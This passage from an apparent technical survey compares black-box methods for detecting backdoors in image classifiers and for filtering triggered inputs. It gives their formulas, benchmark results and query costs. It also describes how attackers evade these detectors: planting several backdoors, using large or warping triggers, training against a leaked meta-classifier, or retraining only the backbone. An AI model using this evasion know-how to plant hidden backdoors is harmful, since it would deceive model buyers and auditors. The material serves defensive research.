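B3D did better than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, despite having less access, entirely because it raised fewer false alarms on clean models. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 50 clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged 8. Among the 150 backdoored models, B3D missed three and Neural Cleanse missed two. Dong and colleagues attribute B3D's fewer false alarms to its masks of zeros and ones, which are less able to represent the faint, spread-out patterns that caused the false alarm above. A defender with the parameters could presumably use such masks too, so the result isn't a reason to work without gradients.

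The accuracy figures also slightly overstate performance, because a backdoored model counts as correctly classified if the method flags the true target class, even if it also flags classes the attacker did not target. On traffic sign models with a one-pixel trigger, B3D flagged extra classes in 33 of 43 cases. Some of these extra classes may be real weaknesses. Dong and colleagues examined one CIFAR-10 model with an extra flagged class and found a second working backdoor, created as a side effect of planting the first.

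B3D used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as clean data, which is more than many customers have. For the synthetic version, Dong and colleagues started from random noise and altered it through queries until the model placed 100 images in each class. The images had to be spread evenly because if the model already put most of them in class c, a tiny patch would be enough to send the rest there, and c would look infected even in a model without a backdoor. Starting from noise did not work for the larger ImageNet images, so they used images from an image generator instead.

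### Working from labels alone

B3D cannot run on hard labels because it cannot compute its loss from them. A defender could instead count how many images change class, but a random patch at the start of the search usually changes none, so every candidate scores the same.

Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, get round this by looking for something other than the trigger. They take one clean image at a time and search for a small change μ, added to that image alone, that moves it into class c:

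minimise ℓ(c, f(x + μ)) + λ · |μ|

This is an ordinary adversarial example. Guo and colleagues prove that a version of this objective, with a penalty on the number of changed pixels, sets an upper limit on the loss that Neural Cleanse minimises. Minimising the number of pixels is intractable, so in practice they penalise the total size of the change, μ. They look for a backdoor in how μ is distributed over the image. In a clean model, the change tends to spread thinly. If the model has a backdoor with target class c, changing the trigger's pixels is by far the easiest way to reach c, so most of the change is concentrated there. They prove that this happens for linear models and kernel classifiers as the number of poisoned examples grows without limit, but for deep networks they have only experimental evidence.

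They still need a gradient, and hard labels can provide one near a boundary between classes. The method blends the image with another image that the model already puts in c, and finds the border by repeated halving, much as an attacker can locate the boundary of the loan classifier. It then adds many small random changes u_i to the image on the border and notes which of them land in c:

G = (1/N) · Σ (S_i − S̄) · u_i

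S_i is +1 if the model answers c and −1 if it answers anything else, and S̄ is the average of the S_i. On the border, roughly half the changes fall on each side, so every answer is informative. Far from the border, every S_i would be the same, so G would be zero. The experiments used 200 random changes for each estimate.

To measure how concentrated μ is, the method divides the size of the change at each pixel by the total and takes the largest value, the peak. Guo and colleagues computed 1,000 changes on a CIFAR-10 network with a 4-by-4 trigger. For the infected class, 47% of the peaks were no higher than the highest peak from the clean classes, because some images are easy to push over the border in other ways. A defender who looked at one image would therefore miss the backdoor 47% of the time. A defender who takes the highest of six peaks misses it only if all six are low, and the chance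 of that is

0.47⁶ ≈ 0.011

or about 1%.

That calculation assumes that the six images are independent and that the 47% figure applies to other models. The results suggest that it does not always apply. AEVA uses 40 images from each class, which should make misses vanishingly rare, yet it got 8.3% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models wrong. A likely reason is that in some models the change is poorly concentrated for nearly every image, so taking more images doesn't help. Extra images also raise the highest peak of the clean classes. Partly for this reason, AEVA adds up the peaks for each target class and applies the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse, with a limit of 4 on the index, instead of setting a fixed limit on the peaks. Guo and colleagues chose the limit of 4 using a separate set of clean and backdoored models, which a customer with a single model does not have.

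The AEVA evaluation used 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three image datasets. Detection of a backdoored model counted as correct only if AEVA named the infected class and no other, a stricter rule than B3D's.

| Image set | Backdoored models correct | Clean models correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 96.7% | 99.2% |

AEVA's lowest score was 86.7%, for the sticker-like triggers of BadNets on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC there was 0.930, compared with 0.976 for Neural Cleanse, but for the same attack on TinyImageNet, AEVA's AUROC was higher, at 0.988 to 0.956. Going without probabilities and gradients hurt detection only slightly in these tests.

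AEVA is weak against large triggers. On TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, it got at least 71.7% of models right when the trigger was smaller than 14 by 14. It could not identify the infected class for larger triggers, because the change spreads over so many pixels that no peak stands out. A 14 by 14 trigger covers less than 5% of the image. Guo and colleagues argue that large triggers are impractical because they are easy to see. That is reasonable for a sticker on a road sign, but less so for a system that processes uploaded photographs that no one looks at.

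Planting several backdoors also defeats AEVA. It was right at least 78.3% of the time when fewer than three of ten classes were infected. With three or more, the infected classes are no longer outliers, so AEVA's outlier test fails. Neural Cleanse and B3D also use an outlier test, so they share this problem. An attacker who knows about the test can add more backdoors, although this may make the model easier to catch in other ways.

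For faint triggers that cover the whole image, Guo and colleagues suggest a much less demanding check: add slight random noise to clean images and measure how many the model misclassifies. In their test, a model with such a trigger, blended in at 10% strength, misclassified 67.8% of the noisy images, while a clean model misclassified 0.2%. With a faint 4-by-4 trigger, the rate was 1.41%, so the check is of little use for small triggers.

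### Searching one family of triggers at a time

Popovic and colleagues presented DeBackdoor at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. A backdoor is useful to an attacker because its trigger has a high attack success rate, so DeBackdoor searches directly for such a trigger instead of comparing classes with one another. It reports a backdoor if the best trigger it finds has a success rate above 95%.

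The attack success rate is a poor guide for a search, because it changes only when some image switches class. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version. For each clean image x with correct label y, let δ be the model's score for the attacker's label on the triggered image, minus its highest score for any other label. The smoothed rate over b images is

cASR = (1/b) · Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Suppose a candidate trigger gives the target class a probability of 0.30 on some image and another class 0.70, so that δ is −0.4. A small alteration changes this to 0.40 and 0.60, and δ rises to −0.2. The image keeps its label and the ordinary success rate stays the same, but with λ set to 10, for illustration, the image's contribution rises from 0.018 to 0.119. (This λ is unrelated to the weight in Neural Cleanse. It controls how sharp the smoothing is, and a very large value gives back the ordinary success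 rate.)

Popovic and colleagues probably calculate δ from the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. They report their best results with λ = 0.6 and rates above 0.99. If δ were a difference between probabilities, it could not exceed 1, and the smoothed rate with that λ could not exceed about 0.65. A defender who sees only probabilities could still calculate δ, because the difference between two raw scores equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, though heavy rounding by the API would make the result less accurate. Hard labels would be a bigger problem, because they allow only the unsmoothed rate, and Popovic and colleagues found that detection got significantly worse as they reduced the smoothing.

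The search method is simulated annealing, an old technique for problems with many dead ends:

1. Start with a random trigger from the chosen family.
2. Alter it slightly at random. For a patch, this means changing a pixel, the shape or the position.
3. Stamp the new trigger on 32 clean images, query the model and compute the smoothed rate.
4. If the new trigger scores higher, keep it. If it scores lower, keep it anyway with a probability that starts near 1 and falls towards 0.
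5. Repeat for 10,000 steps, and run the whole search again for each possible target class.

The probability in the fourth step depends on a "temperature",

T = ε · (1/(n + ε) − 1/(s + ε))

where n is the number of the current step, s is the total number of steps, and ε sets how fast the temperature drops. T reaches zero at the last step. Accepting worse triggers early on lets the search leave a region where every small alteration makes things worse but a much better trigger lies elsewhere. Simply climbing uphill would get stuck there. Popovic and colleagues point to proofs that simulated annealing reaches the best solution given enough steps. These proofs don't tell a defender whether 10,000 steps were enough for a particular model.

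The choice of trigger family determines what counts as a "slight alteration". A patch has a position, a size and a pattern. A blended trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. WaNet is an attack that warps the image slightly, so the search varies the warp, which is defined by a small grid of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 control points. With two numbers per point, the search has only 18 to 72 values to find. LIRA is an attack that uses a second network to generate faint noise suited to each image, but DeBackdoor looks for one fixed noise pattern that works on all images. This succeeds because a model trained to respond to many tailored patterns also tends to respond to some fixed ones.

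Some attacks shift each class to a different target. For these attacks, DeBackdoor runs its search on images from one class at a time and tries each possible target, which takes about 90 searches for ten classes.

### How the methods did on harder backdoors

B3D and AEVA did well in their authors' own tests, mostly against attacks in the style of BadNets. *Neural Cleanse*'s approach had already struggled with deliberately hidden backdoors. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report on a competition they ran in 2022 with thousands of purpose-built networks. (A trojan is another name for a backdoor.) They made each backdoored network by further training a clean one, with penalties for behaving differently from clean networks. They also trained it to ignore patterns similar but not identical to the trigger, which removes many of the accidental triggers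 that a search could otherwise find.

On these networks, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.737, and two other well-known detectors reached only 0.634 and 0.629. The winning entry reached 0.9998. It calculated simple statistics from each layer's parameters and learned from labelled examples which values went with a backdoor. Hiding the backdoors had therefore left clear traces in the parameters, but a defender with only queries could not have used this method because it requires access to those parameters.

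Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor, B3D and AEVA on networks from the competition. DeBackdoor outperformed the other two at telling clean networks from backdoored ones, naming the target class and locating the trigger. Its AUROC was perfect for blended triggers on all four image sets and for patches on three of them, but fell to 0.9 for patches on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits. Popovic and colleagues also write that DeBackdoor outperformed every entry in the competition. That is hard to reconcile with the MNIST result, which would keep its overall AUROC below 0.9998, unless the comparison used different networks.

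The three methods differed more on WaNet and LIRA. On WaNet, AEVA performed close to chance, and B3D beat chance only on MNIST, the simplest image set. DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.00 against both attacks in every version tested. B3D and AEVA search for a fixed pattern, but WaNet warps the image instead of adding one. The outlier test also failed in the versions where each class shifts to a different target, because many classes were then infected at once. B3D and AEVA did better on LIRA, probably because those models also respond to some fixed patterns.

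DeBackdoor had a considerable advantage against WaNet. Popovic and colleagues took the range of grid sizes from the paper that introduced the attack, so the search started with the right kind of trigger and only had to find its specifics. A defender facing an unknown attack would be in a worse position.

The perfect scores also don't show where to set the limit for flagging a model. AUROC measures whether backdoored models score higher than clean ones, but a customer with one model has nothing to compare it with. For LIRA, the backdoored models' average smoothed rate was 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on traffic signs. When each class had its own target, the averages fell to 67.8% and 59.3%. The standard limit of 95% would miss many of these models. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the limit for such attacks, since clean models scored only 10 to 16% in that search. But clean models scored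 up to 48% in the search for warps, so the right limit depends on the trigger family, and finding it requires some clean models for comparison.

In other tests, DeBackdoor detected most backdoors that affected only one victim class, while Neural Cleanse missed most of them. DeBackdoor's weakest results were on traffic signs, where it detected 76% of models with blended triggers of this kind and 74% of those with colour filters.

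All these methods find a trigger that works, but it is often not the one the attacker chose. When Neural Cleanse searched a model whose real trigger covered 3,481 pixels, it found one with a total mask size of 311 in a different part of the image. Dong and colleagues tested five CIFAR-10 models with a one-pixel trigger and found many other positions where it worked just as well. In the competition, even the best reconstruction of the trigger's position and shape had an overlap score of 28.4%, where 100% is a perfect match. DeBackdoor's patterns hardly resembled the originals except on MNIST, although they usually had a higher success rate. Any working trigger is sufficient reason to reject a model, but a filter built around it may not detect the attacker's version.

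### Triggers that nobody planted

A natural backdoor is a working trigger that a search finds in a clean model. DeBackdoor found such triggers on MNIST, where the competition's patches measured up to 10 by 10 pixels, about an eighth of a 28-by-28 image. Patches this large can redraw a digit, and the ones the search found for clean networks worked almost every time. Most of them sat in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Popovic and colleagues also checked how well DeBackdoor identified the target class of backdoored networks. On MNIST it was right 94.4% of the time, and in every error it chose the digit 8. A few extra strokes will turn many digits into something like an 8, so the trigger for that class was often stronger than the one the attacker had planted. Clean models on other image sets were also biased toward certain classes.

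Limiting the patch size helps rule out natural triggers, which usually have to cover more of the image than planted ones. But too tight a limit also rules out the planted trigger, and the defender doesn't know its size.

False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. B3D caught 147 of 150 backdoored CIFAR-10 models (98%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 50 clean ones (4%). If one in a hundred models on the market had a backdoor and an auditor tested 10,000 models, B3D would catch 98 of the 100 backdoored ones and flag 396 of the 9,900 clean ones. Four out of five alarms would then be false. This problem isn't visible in the published tests because three quarters of their CIFAR-10 models were backdoored. The 4% rate is also uncertain, since it is based on only two false alarms among 50 clean models.

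Wang and colleagues did not regard their 23 extra faces as a serious problem. They argue that those people really were easier to impersonate and that the user of the model would want to know. That is a good answer for a customer, but an auditor still can't tell from it whether the vendor cheated. It would help to compare the model with clean models for the same task, since they would probably share a natural trigger, but then the auditor needs more than one model.

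Owners also plant triggers for legitimate reasons. Some add a secret trigger to their models that produces an agreed answer, so that they can later prove a copy is theirs. Popovic and colleagues note that DeBackdoor may report these watermarks, since they behave exactly like backdoors.

### What a search costs in queries

B3D tests k random masks and k random patterns at each step, on every image in a batch, and repeats the search for each class. The number of queries is therefore

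2 × samples × batch size × steps × classes

Dong and colleagues give the number of samples, 50, and the number of classes, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for traffic signs. They give no batch size or number of steps, and write only that they ran the search until it converged. With an assumed batch of 32 images and an assumed 1,000 steps, the total for CIFAR-10 is

2 × 50 × 32 × 1,000 × 10 = 32 million queries

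and for the traffic signs it is 137.6 million. With 20 samples instead of 50, which Dong and colleagues found to work about as well, the CIFAR-10 total falls to 12.8 million.

DeBackdoor's published settings are 32 images and 10,000 steps per class. Each step takes 32 queries if the defender stores the current trigger's score instead of recomputing it. AEVA uses 200 queries for each gradient estimate, and makes separate estimates for 40 images from every class other than the target. The AEVA figures in the table assume 10 steps per image and leave out the queries used to find the border.

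| Method | Ten classes | 43 classes | Assumed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | 32 million | 137.6 million | 32 images per batch, 1,000 steps |
| AEVA | 7.2 million | 144.5 million | 10 steps per image |
| DeBackdoor | 3.2 million | 13.8 million | none |

The assumed numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of several, so the table does not prove that AEVA needs fewer queries than B3D for ten classes. How the query counts grow with the number of classes is more certain. AEVA compares every class with every other, so its query count rises roughly with the square of the number of classes, while the counts for B3D and DeBackdoor rise in proportion to it. DeBackdoor's figure covers one family of triggers, and each further family requires more queries, although WaNet and LIRA needed only 1,000 steps.

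Whether this search is practical depends on how the vendor supplies the model. If the model comes as a sealed program that runs on the customer's own computer, queries require only electricity and time, and DeBackdoor needed about a minute per class on a single graphics card. Through an API that accepts 100 queries a second, 3.2 million queries would take about nine hours and 32 million nearly four days. At a tenth of a cent per query, they would cost $3,200 and $32,000. The 32 million queries would also be about twice the traffic of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February, so the vendor might well mistake the search for an attempt to copy the model.

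A defender may be able to save queries by stopping the search early for most classes. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the classes by mask size settles after about ten steps. For the model with 1,283 faces, they continued past that point only for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random, which cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. B3D has the same objective, so the shortcut should work there too, but its gradient estimates are noisier and the ranking might take longer to settle.

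### The trigger must belong to a family that the defender searches

Neural Cleanse and B3D look for a small patch in a fixed place, while AEVA looks for a change concentrated on a few pixels. DeBackdoor covers more kinds of trigger, but someone has to describe each kind first. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which works from a list of known threats, and acknowledge that DeBackdoor may miss a new attack until someone adds a suitable template.

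A search can detect a backdoor without an exact description of its trigger. In one test, the trigger was a green meadow, so the model put pictures of rams in a meadow into the attacker's class but recognised other rams correctly. DeBackdoor has no template for meadows, yet it detected every backdoored model without a false alarm, while Neural Cleanse detected none. With only its ordinary patch template, DeBackdoor also detected an attack that generates a different patch for each image. Planting a backdoor often leaves a model open to simpler triggers than the intended one, and a search can find those. However, the competition networks show that an attacker can remove some of these unintended triggers through further training. A search can also fail when the triggers it considers are too different from the real one, as B3D and AEVA did on WaNet.

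When a search finds a trigger, anyone can check it with a few dozen queries, but a failed search shows only that the defender found no trigger of the kinds it tried in the steps it ran. An attacker who has read the same papers can choose another kind, such as the digital signature of Goldwasser and colleagues. With that trigger, a nearly correct signature has no more effect than a random one, so the model's outputs can't guide the search toward the right one.

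## Can a model be judged without finding its trigger?

Planting a backdoor changes a model's parameters, which can alter its answers to inputs that carry no trigger. These differences in its answers are too small to lower its accuracy on a customer's test data, but they may show up on more unusual inputs. A defender who knew what to look for could then recognise a backdoored model without guessing what kind of trigger the attacker chose.

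Such a method could also work on two-class models, where the trigger searches' outlier test fails. A loan classifier, for example, has only the classes approve and refuse, so a search finds only two patch sizes, and both are equally far from their median. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index is then always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Neural Cleanse flags a model only if the index exceeds 2, so it passes every two-class model, with or without a backdoor.

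### Learning from models with known backdoors

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, train one classifier to judge others. Their method, MNTD, needs class probabilities from the suspect model and a little clean data, which in their experiments was 2% of the training set. It has five steps:

1. Train 2,048 clean shadow models on the clean data, each from different random starting parameters.
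2. Train another 2,048 with backdoors, drawing a random trigger, target class and share of poisoned data (5 to 50%) for each.
3. Send ten inputs, at first random noise, to every shadow model. With ten classes, the answers form a list of 100 probabilities that describes the model.
4. Train a small neural network, the meta-classifier, to turn this list into a score that is high for backdoored models. At the same time, adjust the ten inputs so that the two kinds of model answer them more differently.
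5. Send the ten finished inputs to the suspect model and score its answers.

The random triggers in the second step follow the usual stamping formula with an added transparency α:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

Here t is the trigger pattern, and the mask m covers either a small patch or the whole image. The fourth step uses gradients only from the shadow models, which the defender owns. The defender queries the suspect model just ten times, while a trigger search can take millions of queries.

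Training everything for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card, at 12 seconds per shadow model. Checking each digit classifier then took under three thousandths of a second. If each shadow model took an hour to train, the preparation would take 171 days. However, Xu and colleagues also got good results on digits with only 256 shadow models.

Across nine tests on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, MNTD averaged an AUROC of 0.97. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.92 for patch triggers and 0.95 for blended triggers, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.54 and 0.57. A version trained only on clean shadow models did no better than chance in two of the nine tests, so MNTD generally needs examples of backdoors to learn from.

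### Testing how well a model adapts

BProm, the method in *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses only about 20 shadow models. It relies on visual prompting, which gives a trained classifier a new task without changing its parameters. The defender takes labelled pictures from another image set, shrinks them and surrounds each with the same border of coloured noise, then adjusts the border so that the model classifies as many pictures correctly as possible. Without access to the suspect model's gradients, the defender tries many borders and uses the returned probabilities to choose better ones.

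Huang and colleagues expect a backdoored model to adapt poorly to a new task. A small change can move an input from any class into the target class, so the target's region touches all the others. The classes of a clean image set do not relate to one another this way, and no border added to the images can fully make up for the mismatch. In their tests on CIFAR-10 models, accuracy on the new task was 32.9% with one target class, 24.3% with two and 23.4% with three.

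A model may adapt poorly for other reasons, so BProm does not rely on accuracy alone. The defender trains ten clean shadow models and ten with a backdoor, fits a border to each, and records the probabilities each model gives for a sample of the new pictures. The defender then trains a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the two groups apart from these probabilities, and uses it to classify the suspect model. Besides the second image set, the defender needs clean images for the original task, equal in number to 1–10% of the standard test set. Preparation took 4.8 hours for ResNet18, a common image network.

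On CIFAR-10, BProm had an AUROC of 1.000 against all eight attacks in the main comparison, including the image-warping attack WaNet, although its shadow models contained only BadNets triggers. Its average AUROC on traffic signs was 0.983. These results suggest that different attacks leave a common trace.

Other results in the same paper are less encouraging. With a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.000 when the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data, 0.933 at 10% and only 0.607 at 5%. Yet the score was also perfect in the main comparison, where the same kind of attack poisoned 0.3% of the data. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. When they replaced the second image set with photographs of house numbers, detection of WaNet on traffic sign models fell to 0.500, which is chance. They also acknowledge that BProm performs poorly when a backdoor shifts each class to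 a different target.

### Mapping the regions around clean images

MNTD and BProm both need probabilities. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, need only hard labels and 60 clean images. They take three of the images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and look at the flat plane that passes through them. Each point on it is an image

x = x₁ + a · (x₂ − x₁) + b · (x₃ − x₁)

where a and b are two numbers. When both are 0 this is the first image, and when both are ½ it is an equal blend of the other two. The defender lays a grid of 100 by 100 points over the plane, extending well beyond the three images, and asks the model to label every point. Colouring the points by label produces a map.

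In a clean model, the three images' classes hold fairly large regions of the map. In most backdoored models these regions shrink and the target class surrounds them, sometimes covering 80 to 90% of the map. Model X-ray measures this in two ways. One is the share of the map that belongs to the three images' own classes. The other is the Rényi entropy, which is low when one class dominates:

H = (1 / (1 − α)) · ln Σ p_i^α

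Here p_i is class i's share of the map and α is 10. H would be about 2.30 if ten classes had equal shares and about 0.25 if one class covered 80% of the map. For CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues flag models with H below 0.873. If only one class is infected, the largest region also identifies the target class.

The method averages over 20 maps, which takes 200,000 queries regardless of the number of classes. An ordinary API might reject some of them, because points far from the three images have pixel values outside the valid range. For example, if a pixel is 0.2 in the first image and 0.8 in the second, going five times as far in the same direction gives 3.2, which is above the maximum of 1.

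For each image set, Su and colleagues trained 20 clean models, plus 20 backdoored models for each of seven attacks. The table gives AUROCs, which for Model X-ray are based on its area measure.

| Image set | Neural Cleanse, average | MNTD, average | Model X-ray, average | Model X-ray, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | 0.603 | 0.892 | 0.747 |
| Traffic signs | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.978 | 0.902 |
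| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.582 | 0.980 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 0.872 | 0.527 | 0.944 | 0.878 |

Model X-ray did better than Neural Cleanse on average, even though Neural Cleanse had access to the models' parameters. But further tests showed that a blended trigger can escape Model X-ray's entropy measure. WaNet makes the clean images' regions larger instead of smaller, so a defender who flags only small regions would accept the backdoored model. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes were targets, the area measure fell to 0.746 and the entropy measure to 0.423, which is worse than chance.

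### Sending random numbers to the last layer

An image classifier usually has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers h, and a head, which turns that list into a score for each class. In the simplest case, the score for class i is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where w_i is a list of weights and b_i a constant. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, leave out the image and send random values of h straight to the head. Their method, HTell, converts the scores into probabilities and averages them for each class. If ten classes shared the random inputs equally, each would average 0.1. A backdoor tends to enlarge the target's region, so its average rises. For one group of ten-class models, Yu and colleagues set the limit at 0.179.

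In the main test, HTell caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. It needs no images, but the defender must be able to insert values of h directly, which an ordinary API doesn't allow because it accepts an image and calculates h internally. The defender must also know the model's architecture and the rough range of h. With the wrong type of random numbers, detection for one architecture fell from 98.1% to 57.1%.

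Yu and colleagues stress that HTell does not read the head's parameters. This gives the owner little protection if the head follows the simple formula, because the defender could solve for the parameters as with the loan classifier. ResNet18 passes 512 numbers to its head, so 513 queries would recover the entire layer. An owner worried about copying might allow such queries from a trusted auditor but probably not from the public.

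An attacker can also train a clean model, freeze its head and plant the backdoor by retraining only the backbone on poisoned data. HTell caught 10.7% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, and the attack reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Sending the random numbers to an earlier layer raised detection to about 90%, but that requires access even deeper inside the model.

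### Do the defender's models resemble the attacker's?

MNTD and BProm learn from shadow models, while Model X-ray and HTell don't but still use models already known to be clean or backdoored to set their detection thresholds. All four methods work only if a real attacker's model differs from a clean one in roughly the same way as the defender's examples do.

This assumption is attractive because the defender does not have to specify the right family of triggers. Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on small square patches and faint whole-image patterns, then tested it on larger triggers in the shape of an apple, a heart or a watermark. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 0.89 and 0.98. It was at least 0.98 for backdoors that shift each class to a different target, and at least 0.92 for two attacks that plant the backdoor without poisoning the training set. MNTD achieved this even though its shadow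 models were right only 39% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 61% for the suspect models.

Unfamiliar training data and architectures hurt detection more. When the CIFAR-10 shadow models were trained on a different set of photographs, the AUROC for patches fell from 0.92 to 0.83. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 for architectures that were not used to train the meta-classifier.

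MNTD did much worse when Su and colleagues retested it, as the table shows. They attribute this to unfamiliar attacks, but MNTD also scored only 0.525 on CIFAR-10 models with BadNets patches, the kind of trigger it trains on, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The networks themselves may be the problem, since a backdoor's side effects could be fainter in a more accurate network. The CIFAR-10 networks in the BProm experiments reached about 94% accuracy, while the suspect models Xu and colleagues tested reached only 61%.

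An attacker can also choose a backdoor that the shadow models don't represent. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) describes a selective backdoor for malware detectors, which works only for one chosen family of malicious programs. MNTD detected ordinary backdoors in the same detectors, but its AUROC on the selective kind was below 0.557 for all three families tested, even after the researchers trained it on a wider range of triggers.

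An attacker who obtains the meta-classifier and its ten inputs can train a backdoored model to get a low score. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked. To counter it, they give the meta-classifier new random parameters, keep them secret, and tune only the inputs. This version had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.97 against attackers who trained their models against random meta-classifiers of their own.

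Defenders with full access to a model still need suitable examples. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded several years of work on backdoor detection through its TrojAI programme. In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that methods that look for anomalies in a model's parameters worked best on small models with reference sets available, and performed much worse on large ones. Trigger search took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Techniques that worked for images often failed for language.

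### What a suspicious score proves

The score from a method like MNTD expresses only a degree of suspicion, though it may look like a probability. As with DeBackdoor, a customer with one model can't tell from a high AUROC how high a score is too high.

MNTD flags a model as backdoored if it scores above the median of MNTD's shadow models. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that, in a reimplementation on CIFAR-10, the test models generally scored above this threshold, including clean ones, so MNTD would have flagged nearly all of them. Qiu and colleagues likewise found MNTD unsuitable for judging a single model despite its good AUROC. If all the suspect models score higher than the shadow models, perhaps because they had more training data, MNTD can still rank them correctly even though its threshold is useless. Qiu and colleagues also found that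 slight changes to MNTD's settings could make even the ranking fail, and judged it the least robust of the three detectors they examined.

Model X-ray's thresholds do not carry over between tasks. Su and colleagues flag a CIFAR-10 model if the clean images' classes cover less than 18.4% of the map, but for CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4.0%. With thresholds chosen from a small set of models, accuracy on publicly available models was 87.5% for CIFAR-10, 93.75% for traffic signs and 100% for CIFAR-100. The test was probably small, since 93.75% is 15 out of 16.

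A detector may correctly flag a poisoned model that no one can exploit. In one BProm experiment, a small blended trigger worked on only 1.6% of images, yet BProm separated the poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. BProm had detected the effects of poisoned training rather than a working backdoor. An auditor investigating tampering would want to know about the poisoning, but the vendor could fairly reply that the trigger was harmless. An honest vendor's model might also score high, because clean models can have natural backdoors. Reese and colleagues trace these to false shortcuts learned in training, such as associating cows with grass.

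Anyone can check a trigger, but the vendor would have to trust the auditor's shadow models, inputs and cutoff to accept a score as proof. Publishing these would make the verdict easier to check, but would also let the next attacker train against them. A customer can still reject a model on suspicion alone, because it doesn't have to buy it.

A score can also reduce the number of queries a trigger search needs. Model X-ray often identifies the likely target class, so DeBackdoor could search only that class. For a ten-class model, this would take a tenth of the queries needed to search every class. If the search succeeds, the defender has a trigger to show the vendor.

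## Can triggered inputs be caught or cleaned as they arrive?

A customer who can't alter a classifier can still screen its inputs. The customer's software can receive each image first, send the model the original and some altered copies, and compare the answers. If the answers suggest a trigger, the software withholds the result and passes the case to a person or a backup system. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, call this kind of filter the last line of defence for someone using an untrusted model without access to its parameters or training data.

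A defender who filters inputs doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker has to send it. The threshold for flagging an input is also easier to set than the threshold for a test of the whole model, because the defender usually has plenty of ordinary inputs and can choose a value that flags, say, 1% of them.

However, even if a million inputs pass the filter, the model may still have a backdoor that the next one triggers. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *SCALE-UP* that filtering does not make the model itself any less vulnerable. The customer therefore has to keep the filter running for as long as the model is in use. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) turns SCALE-UP into a test of the whole model by combining its scores over a set of test images, but the threshold has to be set using a pool of other models.

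### Blending in other images

A typical trigger works on any image, so it should still work when a second image shows through the first. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use this against the attacker. Their filter blends the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and sends the blends to the model. For each blend, it calculates the entropy of the class probabilities y_i, and then it takes the average:

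H_n = −Σ y_i · log₂ y_i

H = (1/N) · Σ H_n

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one class and about 3.32 bits when it assigns equal probability to ten classes. A low average across blends of an input with other images suggests that the input contains a trigger. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the model gave various labels to a handwritten 8 blended with other digits. When the 8 had a small square trigger in the corner, the model labeled every blend as a 7, the attacker's target.

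For example, suppose there are three classes and only two blends. For a clean image, the model returns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first blend and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. The entropies are 1.49 and 1.30, so H is 1.39. For a triggered image, it returns 0.99, 0.01 and 0 for the first blend and 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for the second. The entropies are 0.08 and 0.22, so H is 0.15.

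The threshold comes from clean images alone. On one CIFAR-10 model, their entropy averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a bell curve, 1% of clean images fall below

0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

and Gao and colleagues used 0.28. With this threshold, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. It also caught every triggered image in their test on traffic signs. On handwritten digits with the square trigger, it missed 1.85%.

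Digits may have been harder because the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether the blends receive the same label. If a model confidently labeled one blend a 5 and the next a 3, H would be close to 0, and STRIP would flag the image even if it were clean. Digit classifiers are confident, and their average entropy on clean images was only about 0.2. The formula also requires probabilities, although a customer with hard labels could try counting how often the label changes instead.

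STRIP handles some cases that defeat trigger searches. It caught nearly all triggered images when each of the ten classes had its own trigger. It also separated clean images from triggered ones when the trigger was a faint picture covering the whole image, but the margin was narrow. The lowest entropy of a clean image was 0.0035, and the highest of a triggered image was 0.0024.

### Brighter, corrupted and noisier copies

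SCALE-UP needs only hard labels. It multiplies every pixel value by each number n in a set S, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and calculates the share of these brighter copies that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (number of n in S for which f(n · x) = f(x)) / |S|

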